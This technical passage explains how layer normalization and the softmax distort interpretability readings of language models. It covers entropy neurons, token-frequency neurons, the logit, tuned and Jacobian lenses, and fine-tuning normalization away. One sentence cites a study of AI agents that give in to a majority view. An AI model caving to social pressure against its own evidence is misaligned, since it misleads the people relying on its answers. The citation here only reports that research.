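Surprisingly, GPT-2 small's unembedding barely uses some directions in the stream, even though it maps 768 coordinates to 50,257 logits and so has room to use them all. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) examined the matrix with a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in the stream and ranks them by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. The amplification drops almost to zero around the 755th direction. The entropy neurons write almost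 entirely into the remaining dozen or so directions, which Stolfo and colleagues call an effective null space.

Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout, which randomly zeroes some activity during training, helps create this space. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, and the version with dropout had lower values overall, especially among the ten or so smallest. The comparison covers only one pair of small models, and they don't rule out entropy neurons in models trained without dropout.

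### Holding the scale fixed

To test the mechanism directly, Stolfo and colleagues selected six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small that had large weights but affected all logits almost equally. On 25,600 tokens of web text, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in the loss, first with the layer normalization scale recomputed and then with it frozen at its original value. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for the entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect.

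They call the result with the frozen scale the "direct effect", as McGrath and colleagues do, and the result with the recomputed scale the "total effect".

Freezing the layer normalization scale removed around 80 percent of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma. These shares are rough because a neuron's two effects on the loss can cancel on some tokens, which an average of absolute changes hides. Still, the gap between models is large enough to suggest that many neurons labeled as entropy neurons also favor particular tokens. Separately, Baroni and colleagues found that the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium lose their effect in a version of the model without layer normalization.

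### What the neurons do in ordinary text

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small, number 2378 in layer 11, works as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but prevents very large losses on confident wrong ones. In one passage, the model wrongly assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss.

The effect is clearest in repeated text, where a model can become very confident by copying what came next the first time. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on sequences of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. When they capped the neuron's activation during the copy at its average from the first half, entropy fell by up to 70 percent. For shorter repetitions in natural text, it fell by up to 20 percent, which is probably a better guide to the neuron's usual importance.

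The neuron seems to respond to repetition in general more than to any particular token. Its average activation during the copy was about 9. It fell to about 4 when Stolfo and colleagues disabled an attention head that detects repeated sequences, but only to about 8 when they replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text. That average can indicate that text is repeating, but not which token comes next.

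### Neurons that follow token frequency

Stolfo and colleagues describe a second group, token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. If fₖ is the frequency of token k and a is the strength of the push, the new probabilities are

p′ₖ ∝ pₖ fₖᵃ

Suppose "the" makes up 5 percent of the training text and "albatross" 0.0001 percent. With a = 0.1, the logit of "the" rises by 1.08 relative to that of "albatross", whatever the text is about. These neurons do favor some tokens over others, so direct logit attribution detects them and freezing the scale does not remove their effect.

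Stolfo and colleagues identified these neurons by replacing a neuron's activation with its average, restoring the original component of the logits along the log-frequency direction, and measuring how much of the effect on the loss disappeared. About 60 percent of the effect disappeared for the clearest examples in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B.

One of these neurons, in Pythia 410M, moves the output toward the token frequency distribution when its activation rises, even though its weights lower the logits of common tokens and raise those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so moving toward the frequency distribution means making them less likely. Someone who looked only at the neuron's logit contributions might conclude that it moves the output away from that distribution.

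More recent work looks for the frequency information in the unembedding itself. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters and found in each a single direction d whose logits approximately reproduce the token frequencies. They split the normalized final stream y into a multiple of d and a perpendicular remainder:

y = λd + y_context

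The output probabilities are then proportional to fₖ^λ times a factor from the remainder. They interpret this factor as the evidence from the context. Averaged over 200 Wikipedia passages, λ fell as coherent text accumulated. When they shuffled the tokens, λ stayed high.

They argue that token-frequency neurons merely reflect this direction, and that any component can adjust the model's reliance on frequency by writing along it. That seems plausible, but separating the part along d from the remainder does not fully isolate reliance on frequency. The remainder is perpendicular to d in the residual stream, but the unembedding does not generally preserve right angles, so the remainder's logits can still favor common tokens. λ also depends on the normalization scale. An entropy neuron that doubles the scale halves λ, which would count as less reliance on frequency even though the model has become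 less certain.

Intervening on the direction has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues multiplied λ by 0.65 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which removed 14.3 percent of its errors on grade-school mathematics problems and raised accuracy from 87.7 to about 89.5 percent. Equally large changes in a random direction only lowered accuracy. In a wider test, all nine models improved at their best setting, but only two improved significantly, and choosing the best of several settings makes an improvement more likely to appear. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) stopped a model from writing along a token-frequency direction at all, which did not help on the tasks it studied.

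### Tests in newer models

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found entropy neurons in models with up to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama-3-8B these neurons had smaller weights than other neurons, so looking for large weights is not a reliable way to find them. Tighidet and colleagues instead selected neurons that write mostly into the null space and have little effect on the differences between logits. This method selected 12 neurons in Phi-1.5, about 0.15 percent of the last layer.

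To test whether entropy neurons suppress copying from the context, they then gave each model a false statement and asked it to complete the same sentence, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". Some of Phi-1.5's answers matched neither the false statement nor the model's own knowledge. Disabling the entropy neurons turned 2.5 percent of these answers into copies of the false statement, compared with 0.3 percent for random sets of neurons. For answers that had matched the model's own knowledge, the figures were only 0.4 and 0.2 percent. The paper's summary, that these neurons inhibit the use of context in favor of stored knowledge, is therefore stronger than the Phi-1.5 result supports.

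The changed answers imply that the selected neurons also affect the logits directly, perhaps just enough to decide close cases. The models always chose the most probable token, and dividing all the logits by the same number cannot change which token that is. Llama-3-8B has no bias in its final normalization, so a neuron that acted only through the scale could not have changed any of its answers. Yet Tighidet and colleagues report a change rate of 6.2 percent for that model, compared with 2.5 percent for Phi-1.5.

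Besides single neurons, the mechanism also appears in directions that a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activity down into simpler parts, extracts from a language model. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), some of these directions in the null space changed the entropy much more than random ones did, and an intervention on RMSNorm reduced the effect. One pair of opposite directions closely tracked the entropy of the output, much like the pair of opposite neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found. But other directions in the same space had almost no effect, so writing into the null space is not enough to control confidence.

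### Is confidence a kind of evidence?

The explanation of such a neuron depends on the choice of target. The table shows the neuron's effect on each class as the logits change from (4, 2, 0) to (2, 1, 0).

| Measure | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in logit | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Change in log-odds | −1.19 | +0.89 | +1.81 |
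| Change in probability | −0.20 | +0.13 | +0.07 |

Direct logit attribution misses the neuron. Its effect shows up in the raw logits, but the sign of the change depends on the shift common to all of them. If the stream also contributed −100 to every logit, the logits would change from (−96, −98, −100) to (−48, −49, −50), and the neuron would appear to support all three classes. The common shift doesn't affect log-odds or probability, but both make the neuron look like evidence against the first class and for the other two.

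That reading is wrong, because the signs depend only on which class is ahead. When the scale grows slightly, a class's probability falls if its logit is above the probability-weighted average of all the logits, which is 3.70 here, and rises if it is below. On an input where the third class was ahead, the same activity would lower that class's probability. Differences between logits don't help either, because they shrink too. Only the order of the logits and the ratios between their differences stay the same.

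It therefore seems better not to count this effect as class evidence, even though the neuron does causally affect the probability. Research on human decisions makes a related distinction, which *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applies to the confidence language models express in words. First-order accounts treat confidence as a readout of the same signals that drive the choice, while second-order accounts hold that it also involves separate signals. An entropy neuron fits the second-order account better, since it adjusts the confidence of a prediction without changing which token ranks highest.

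But leaving the neuron out of an explanation would also be a mistake. If a system acts only when a probability exceeds 0.8, the neuron in the example determines whether it acts. A language model that samples its tokens will also generate different text when its distribution is flatter.

For components in the last layer, it also helps to report probabilities with the scale both frozen and recomputed, as the previous section advised for other results. In the example, the first class's probability changes by 0 with the scale frozen and by −0.20 with it recomputed, so the whole effect comes through the scale. An ordinary attention head will usually have both a direct effect and an effect through the scale, so these are more two parts of an effect than two kinds of component. The method is less informative for earlier layers, because a neuron there could still affect the choice of token by writing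 to directions that the unembedding ignores but later layers may read.

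## Reading intermediate layers through the final normalization

The logit lens applies the final normalization to the residual stream from earlier layers, although during training that normalization receives only the residual stream after the last layer. The method takes little compute and turns internal vectors into readable words, but its output depends on the normalization as well as on what the earlier layers computed.

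### What the lens computes

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the method and its name. For a residual stream h at any layer, the usual formula is

lens(h) = softmax(W Norm(h))

where Norm is the model's final normalization and W is the unembedding. At the last layer, this is the model's actual output. (A commenter later pointed out that a paper on the language model BERT had described much the same technique a few months earlier.)

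When a 48-layer GPT-2 processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and later layers gave better ones. After "aut", an intermediate prediction was "oreceptor", and the final one was "oregressive". By the middle layers, the final prediction usually ranked near the top. The input token seemed to vanish after the first layer, which led nostalgebraist to suggest that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space". Nostalgebraist qualified this claim in an addendum because some input tokens kept fairly high ranks, notably the rare word "plasma".

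According to the post, the method can work because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and because weight decay favors spreading a computation over many small changes. Even so, a middle layer may not use the same coordinates as the last one.

The unembedding needs normalized input because it was trained together with the final normalization. But the gains, the bias and the typical size of the scale are all suited to the last layer's residual stream. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that the logit lens amounts to zero-ablating all later layers, meaning that their outputs are set to zero. The scale it computes may therefore be one that the model never produces at its output.

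Researchers don't all apply the same normalization. The original plots applied layer normalization's centering and division but not its learned gains and biases. *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives a formula with no normalization, so its logits grow with the length of the residual stream vector. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the "corresponding" normalization at points inside each block, which could mean the block's own. Leaving out the division doesn't change the order of the tokens if there is no bias, but leaving out the gains or using another layer's gains can change it.

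According to *PatchLens* (2026), the usual display is a grid of layers and token positions. Each cell shows the top token and either its probability, its rank or an entropy. Normalization affects these three measures differently.

### A different temperature in every cell

With the gains and centering merged into token k's weight vector wₖ, the lens gives the token the logit

zₖ = wₖ·h / s(h) + βₖ

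Here s(h) is the normalization scale of the intermediate stream. The offset βₖ comes from the normalization's learned bias and is the same for every input and layer. RMSNorm has no bias, so βₖ is zero.

A larger s works like a higher temperature. In the previous section's example, adding a vector that no class's weights respond to doubled s and halved the logits from (4, 2, 0) to (2, 1, 0). Suppose the model has no normalization bias, and a middle layer's stream contains everything that produces the final logits plus such a vector, perhaps an intermediate result that the last layers will use and then erase. The lens then shows (2, 1, 0) at the middle layer and (4, 2, 0) at the end.

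The first class's probability rises from 0.665 to 0.867 between the two readings, even though the later layers add no evidence for that class and only erase something unrelated to the choice. A method such as Nguyen's IG-Lens, which credits each layer with the rise in probability since the previous reading, would credit the layer that did the erasing.

The scale also differs between positions in one layer, so two cells in the same row of the grid can have different softmax temperatures. Using raw logits instead of probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. The colors in nostalgebraist's first plots show the logit of the top guess, which depends on the scale and any shift common to all tokens, as well as the evidence for that token.

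Restricting the reading to a few candidate answers solves only part of the problem. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) uses the lens to compare the confidence of fake-news detectors across layers, measured both over the whole vocabulary and over the two answer letters alone. The large effects differ by at most about 0.05 between the two measures. The two-letter measure depends only on the difference between two logits, so unrelated words and shifts common to both logits can't affect it. But the normalization scale still divides that difference, so the agreement doesn't rule out a change of temperature between layers.

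Without a bias, none of this changes the order of the tokens, and the first class in the example ranks first in both layers.

With a bias, the scale can change which token ranks higher. Each token's logit is then wₖ·h divided by the scale, plus an offset from the bias. Suppose wₖ·h is 6 for "albatross" and 2 for "the", and their offsets are 0 and 3. With a scale of 1, the logits are 6 and 5, so "albatross" ranks higher. With a scale of 2, they are 3 and 4, so "the" ranks higher. The values of wₖ·h are the same in both cases, but a larger scale shrinks their contribution relative to the offsets.

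### Token frequency in the prediction head

The bias mostly favors common tokens, at least in older models. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied the final normalization's bias in two sizes of BERT and four of GPT-2. They ran each model on 5,000 text sequences with and without the bias, averaged its predictions, and measured the KL divergence between that average and the token frequencies in the training text. They also computed the rank correlation between each token's frequency and its βₖ, the product defined above of the bias with the token's output vector.

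| Model | Divergence from token frequencies, with bias | Without bias | Correlation of offset with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| BERT large | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

Removing the bias made rare tokens more probable and common ones less probable in every model. The effect was large in GPT-2 small and slight in the two largest versions, even though the offsets in GPT-2 XL still correlate strongly with frequency. Removing the bias also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 19.4 to 65.9 in GPT-2 small, but only from 11.4 to 12.1 in GPT-2 XL.

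Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT base's final vectors are nearly perpendicular to the bias before it is added, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. Their conclusion that the frequency information isn't in the stream before the prediction head seems too strong. Random vectors with 768 coordinates would average about 0.03, and a small overlap with one direction doesn't rule out frequency information in others. The token-frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found in GPT-2 small write frequency information into the stream.

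As a result, the logit lens can show plausible common words that the layer did nothing to produce. If an intermediate stream lies mostly in directions that have little effect on the logits, the lens output approaches the softmax of the offsets alone. The effect was small in GPT-2 XL, but Kobayashi and colleagues measured it at the last layer. It could be larger at earlier layers, where the stream may contribute less to the logits.

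*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a blog post by a self-described beginner, shows how much this can matter. It uses 60 prompts and records the rank that the lens gives to the model's eventual top token. At the earliest layer of GPT-2 small, the median rank was 43 out of about 50,000, but subtracting the bias offset worsened it to 910. The lens had seemed to do well mostly because the right answer is often a common word.

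The second figure isn't the true rank either. The model chose its answer with the bias included, so removing the bias from only the lens's side of the comparison unfairly lowers the rank of common answers. A fairer baseline would be the rank of the same answers under the offsets alone. If the lens ranks them no higher than that, the layer has added nothing detectable with the lens.

### Tokens that look absent

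Softmax adds a distortion of its own, because a probability near zero can belong to a token that ranks near the top. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens with a logit of 0, plus the token of interest. As that token's logit rises from layer to layer in equal steps, its probability behaves like this:

| Logit | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3% | 1 |
| 10 | 31% | 1 |
| 15 | 98% | 1 |

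On a plot of probabilities, the token seems absent at first and then appears suddenly, even though its logit grew steadily and it ranked first throughout. A token's probability can also be very small because one other token has a much higher logit. If that other token has a logit of 18, a token with a logit of 10 has a probability of 0.03 percent even when it ranks second.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses a plot of this kind to study why telling a language model to avoid a word can backfire. The plot follows the word's probability through 28 layers. All the curves are close to zero from layer 0 to layer 21, which the paper takes to mean that the word is "not yet activated". The curves separate from layer 22 on, and the paper infers that the instruction takes effect there or fails to. The separation in the last layer is real, since the lens is exact there. But the word's logit or rank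 could differ greatly in the earlier layers without the plot showing it, so the plot is weak evidence about where the effect begins. Plotting log-odds would be a simple way to check for such differences.

### Reading one component

Researchers also apply the lens to the output of a single attention head or MLP layer. Normalizing that output by its own scale gives every component the same length, however little it wrote. Suppose the full stream has a length of 20, the normalization divides by length, and two components both favor "albatross":

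| Component | Length of its output | w·c for "albatross" | Divided by its own length | Divided by the stream's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Large | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When normalized by its own scale, the small component seems to support "albatross" more strongly than the large one. In the actual stream, it contributes less than a tenth as much. Direct logit attribution uses the stream's scale, which gives the correct contributions.

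Without a bias, the own-scale version is still useful for finding which tokens a component promotes most, since the component's scale doesn't affect their order. With a bias, the list may be wrong too, because it also reflects an offset that didn't come from the component. A reading of 20 components includes that same offset 20 times. The bias should count once, as a separate contribution.

### Ranks, centered logits and controls

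Each simple correction removes some of these distortions. Ranks avoid the temperature problem in models without a normalization bias, which include most recent open-weight models. They also show whether a token with a tiny probability ranks second or last. But they discard the margins and don't remove the effect of token frequency. Models with RMSNorm still have to represent frequency somewhere, and Liu and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that does so.

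Centered logits, which subtract the mean over the vocabulary, and differences between two tokens' logits both still depend on the scale. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses both. In one of its examples, the logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect" after a sentence about a programmer. That number is comparable with other differences in the same cell, but a difference of 10 in another layer needn't mean half as much evidence. Dividing the centered logits by their standard deviation over the vocabulary would also cancel the scale if there is no bias, but it would discard real differences in confidence along with the artificial ones.

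The bias offset is a known vector, so it is easy to subtract. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies a chess-playing network that normalizes after each addition to the residual stream, so later normalizations can't simply be skipped. The paper sets the outputs of later layers to zero and keeps their normalizations, but removes the biases of those normalizations.

A control token can catch distortions that nobody has identified. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tests whether AI agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise. It records how often a relevant name appears among the 100 highest-ranked tokens and subtracts the same figure for a control name. This is a good design, provided the two names are about equally common. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) takes other precautions by using only the last ten layers and treating a reading as a sign that information is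 decodable, not as evidence of what causes the output.

### Normalization or a change of basis?

None of these corrections helps if a middle layer represents tokens in different directions from the last layer. Suppose the unembedding weights are (1, 0) for "albatross" and (0, 1) for "fulmar". A middle layer's stream is (1, 3), and the last layers swap the two coordinates, producing (3, 1). The lens shows "fulmar" at the middle layer, but the model answers "albatross". This happens because the layers before the swap store the support for "albatross" in the coordinate that the unembedding uses for "fulmar". Normalization doesn't cause the mismatch, since the stream has the same length in both places.

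The two kinds of error can partly be told apart. The scale can't cause a model to rank tokens wrongly if its normalization has no bias, and if there is a bias, it favors the same tokens whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. A fixed offset can't explain this, since the input token changes from position to position, and neither can temperature. It must come from the stream's content and how the stream represents that content.

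Belrose and colleagues compared the lens's average output with the model's average output in GPT-Neo-2.7B and found a divergence of 4 to 5 bits in most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested. They argue that the lens's readings across layers can't represent a rational observer updating its beliefs, because anyone who knew the direction of the error could bet against it. The bias offset, the temperature and a change of basis could all contribute to this error, and the measurement doesn't separate them.

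They also compared the patterns of variation in Pythia 12B's residual stream at different layers. Two coordinates with extremely high variance appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. With those coordinates removed, the patterns drifted apart smoothly as the distance between layers grew, which suggests a gradual change of basis. The two coordinates can also inflate the normalization scale.

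### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for both problems. It gives each layer a translator, made up of a learned matrix A and a learned vector b, and applies it before the final normalization:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W Norm(A h + b))

Training adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the result and the model's final output. The model itself stays fixed.

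The translator can undo a swap like the one above. It can't remove the division by the scale, but it can compensate for it on average. For example, b can add length in a direction orthogonal to every token's weights, which makes the layer's predictions less confident overall, and A can shrink an extreme coordinate. Because all positions in a layer share one translator, differences in scale between them can remain.

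The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in all the models that Belrose and colleagues tested, and its average output was much closer to the model's own. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had failed. They also used each lens to find how many layers Pythia 12B needed before its top answer to each example stopped changing, and compared this with how late in training the model had learned that example. The tuned lens gave a stronger correlation on 8 of 11 tasks. On one task, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

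These gains don't show how much of the problem came from normalization, because the translator corrects everything at once. Fitting a single temperature for each layer, then adding b, then adding A would separate the contributions. A tuned lens also doesn't remove the effect of token frequency and isn't designed to. When a layer contains little usable information, the best match to the final output is close to the model's average output, so common tokens should still rank first.

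The main worry about a trained translator is that it may compute an answer the model hasn't reached yet. Belrose and colleagues guard against one version of this by training on the model's own output instead of the true next token, so the translator isn't rewarded for predicting that token better than the model does. They also tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they removed one direction at a time from the stream and measured how much the lens output and the model's output changed. The rank correlation was 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens output also mattered to the model's.

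That is good evidence that the lens doesn't depend on irrelevant information, but it doesn't show that the layer has already computed the answer the lens displays. If a stream contains "the planet fourth from the Sun" and "color", a translator might learn to output "red" before the model has retrieved "Mars". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relays the objection that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer on prompts with unstated intermediate steps.

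The choice of lens doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses in one analysis, and its results did not change significantly, though the check used only 100 prompts and one training run per lens.

### Jacobian lenses

A newer approach replaces the trained translator with an average derivative. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change in the stream at one layer affects the final stream at the same and later positions. They average the resulting matrices of derivatives over positions and 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is then

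J-lens(h) = softmax(W Norm(J h))

If J leaves the stream unchanged, this is the ordinary logit lens. Otherwise it shows words that the stream tends to make the model output, whether as the next token or later. In one example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five.

The J-lens corrects for an average change of basis but doesn't fix the problems of the final normalization. The scale now comes from J h, a vector the model never computed, so the probabilities have no obvious meaning as confidence. Gurnee and colleagues mostly inspect the order of the tokens, which avoids the temperature problem when there is no bias. *REVEAL* (2026) points out that the derivative of the final normalization varies with context, so averaging the effects on the stream and then normalizing isn't the same as averaging the effects on the logits.

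Normalization layers inside the later blocks also affect J, because the derivatives pass through them. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* treats the denominators of these layers as constants when taking the derivatives, as the relevance rules of Ali and colleagues do. The lens still divides by the ordinary scale when applied.

| Lens | Input to the final normalization | Earlier denominators during fitting |
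|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h | No fitting |
| Tuned lens | A h + b | Not involved, since training compares outputs |
| J-lens | J h | Vary with the stream |
| R-lens | J h, with J computed by the altered rules | Frozen |

The R-lens often showed relevant concepts at earlier layers. After "Jordan" in a sentence about the athlete Michael Jordan, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 instead of layer 20. The advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction for an unspoken intermediate concept lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction, although this test used only 30 questions. The method also changes how derivatives pass through the MLP layers, so the improvement can't be attributed to frozen normalization alone.

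The evidence for the J-lens varies by model. In the GPT-2 test described above, it did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers of the small model, both before and after subtracting the bias. The test measured next-token prediction, which is not the main purpose of the J-lens, but the J-lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after that. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so a correction has less to fix there. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports an independent replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, and its author prefers the J-lens to the logit lens in practice.

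A reading can depend on the data used to fit the lens even without a trained translator. He and colleagues fitted J-lenses to English and to Chinese text and applied both to the same internal vectors of Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens on every prompt, while lenses fitted to different samples of the same language did so on at most 10 percent. Some of these differences were only in wording, since the two top tokens drew mainly on the same feature of the unembedding for up to 78 percent of prompts at one layer. But some researchers have used the language of lens readings to argue that models work internally in English. That argument fails if the language can come from the text used to fit the lens.

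## Changing the model to remove the coupling

Researchers can also change the network instead of adjusting the explanation, either by training each class with a separate sigmoid or by removing layer normalization. This can make arbitrary explanations well defined and approximate ones exact, but they then describe the changed network rather than the original.

### A separate sigmoid for each class

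A classifier can treat each class as its own yes-or-no question. A sigmoid turns each logit zᵢ into a probability qᵢ, and the usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

L = −Σᵢ [tᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)]

Here tᵢ is 1 if class i is correct and 0 otherwise. Adding the same number to every logit now changes the loss. With logits (2, 1, 0) and the first class correct, the loss is 2.13. Adding 3 to every logit raises it to 7.07, because the two wrong classes now get high probabilities. Subtracting 1.8 lowers it to about 1.12, its minimum, and subtracting more raises it again. The softmax loss is 0.41 in all these cases. Training with sigmoids therefore determines the shift common to all logits, which the softmax loss does not.

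Li, Xiao and Shen (2025), in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*, similarly describe softmax training as adjusting the relative scores within each example. They say sigmoid training instead pushes the scores of correct classes uniformly high and those of wrong classes uniformly low across all examples.

In a trained sigmoid network, changing one class's logit no longer affects another class's probability, but the other classes in the training set still influence what each unit learns. With enough data and a flexible enough network, qᵢ approaches the true probability of class i given the image, so zᵢ approaches the log-odds of that probability. If every image has exactly one label, these are the log-odds of the class against all the others, and their gradient is the weighted contrast. If the training photographs showed only albatrosses and fulmars, an ideal albatross unit would ignore the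 hooked beak that both birds have.

### Heatmaps from the two kinds of head

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues tested whether the choice of loss affects explanations. They took image networks that had been trained with labels, without labels (MoCov2, BYOL and DINO), or by matching images to captions (CLIP). They froze each network and trained two versions of a new final layer on its features, one with softmax cross-entropy and one with binary cross-entropy, so the two classifiers differed only in the weights of that layer.

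To score an attribution map, they arranged images of different classes in a grid, explained the logit of one class, and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on that class's image. The table gives results for layer-wise relevance propagation on a ResNet-50.

| Original training | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, sigmoid | Grid score, softmax | Grid score, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
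| With labels | 75.5% | 75.6% | 9% | 32% |
| MoCov2 | 67.5% | 66.9% | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 70.1% | 69.3% | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 71.2% | 70.6% | 52% | 92% |

For CLIP, the grid score rose from 19 to 51 percent. Integrated Gradients and LIME, a method that hides parts of the image, also improved. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points among the ResNets and vision transformers for which the paper lists both accuracies, and some networks became more accurate.

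The improvement was less consistent elsewhere. On ordinary ResNets trained without labels, Grad-CAM and gradient times input did not reliably improve. On vision transformers, the share of attribution inside an object's bounding box rose by at most 2.3 points and sometimes fell slightly. When Gairola and colleagues deleted the least important pixels first, sigmoid heads made predictions on ordinary ResNets consistently more stable only when relevance propagation ranked the pixels. The large gains therefore come mainly from the grid test, which measures how well a map distinguishes between several objects.

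Gairola and colleagues suggest that the common shift causes the gap between the two losses. The two equivalent softmax classifiers mentioned earlier, which differ only by such a shift, scored 65.7 and 11.9 percent on the grid test. This shows that a shift can greatly change the score, but not that it explains the gap. Plain gradient descent tends to keep the mean of the softmax weights small, so a softmax head need not have a large arbitrary shift.

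The large shift may be in the sigmoid head. In ImageNet, a class is correct for about one image in a thousand, or log-odds of −6.9, so most sigmoid logits should be strongly negative. If the weights produce part of that negative level, instead of the bias alone, features of other objects will count against the class. This would raise the grid score, which includes only positive attribution. One could test this by adding the same vector to every row of the softmax head so that its mean row matches the sigmoid head's. The predictions would not change. If the maps became as good as the sigmoid head's, the shift would be the cause.

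A sigmoid classifier that reports only its highest-scoring class still compares classes to choose it. An attribution map for the winning logit can show what raised that logit, but not why it exceeded the second-highest one.

### Fine-tuning layer normalization away

Removing layer normalization takes more care, because the finished model depends on it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the normalization scale with a constant in every layer of GPT-2 small at once. The loss became undefined or stayed far above 20, and further training could not repair the model. (Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's tokens would give a loss of 10.8.)

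Heimersheim succeeded by replacing the scale in one layer at a time and fine-tuning the model in between, which took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, was 3.00, compared with 2.97 for a control model that was fine-tuned the same way but kept its normalization. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, was 29.5 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for the control. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the loss was 0.05 higher than the control's. Heimersheim estimated that this was like shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

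Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each layer normalization with

gᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / σ̄ + bᵢ

where σ̄ is a fixed average of the scale. The remaining operation is linear apart from the constant bias, so one can merge it into the neighboring weights. They first removed the normalizations before the MLP layers, one by one from the first layer to the last. They then removed those before the attention queries and keys, those before the attention values, and lastly the final normalization. They kept updating each average during fine-tuning and froze it when they removed the layer.

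This tended to fail on the larger models, so they also added an auxiliary loss at the final normalization:

L_aux = λ · average of (σ − σ̂)²

Here σ is the scale at one token and σ̂ is the average scale over the batch. The average leaves out end-of-text markers and the first token of each sequence, whose scales are unusually large. The penalty pushes all tokens toward similar scales, which makes a constant a better substitute for σ.

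The table compares the resulting models with controls fine-tuned for the same number of steps. The filtered Pile excludes sequences with tokens that never appear in OpenWebText.

| Model | OpenWebText, control | OpenWebText, no normalization | Filtered Pile, control | Filtered Pile, no normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
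| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The differences are small, but longer fine-tuning did not close them.

On the unfiltered Pile, the average loss of GPT-2 XL without normalization was 130.22, compared with 2.47 for the control. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused the high average. They contain tabs, form feeds and similar characters that were missing from the fine-tuning text, and the loss on single tokens reached 5 million. The median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

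Baroni and colleagues describe the failure as extreme overconfidence. Layer normalization would have prevented overconfidence on this scale, because it gives the final vector a nearly fixed length before the learned gains are applied, which limits the size of the logits. Dividing by a constant sets no such limit, so an unfamiliar token can produce enormous values in the residual stream and therefore in the logits.

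### Exact attribution, but no better patching

With a constant scale, direct logit attribution equals the direct effect, because removing a component no longer changes the divisor. To measure how much the two differ in ordinary models, Baroni and colleagues computed both for every attention head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences, then divided the average absolute difference by the average size of the direct effect.

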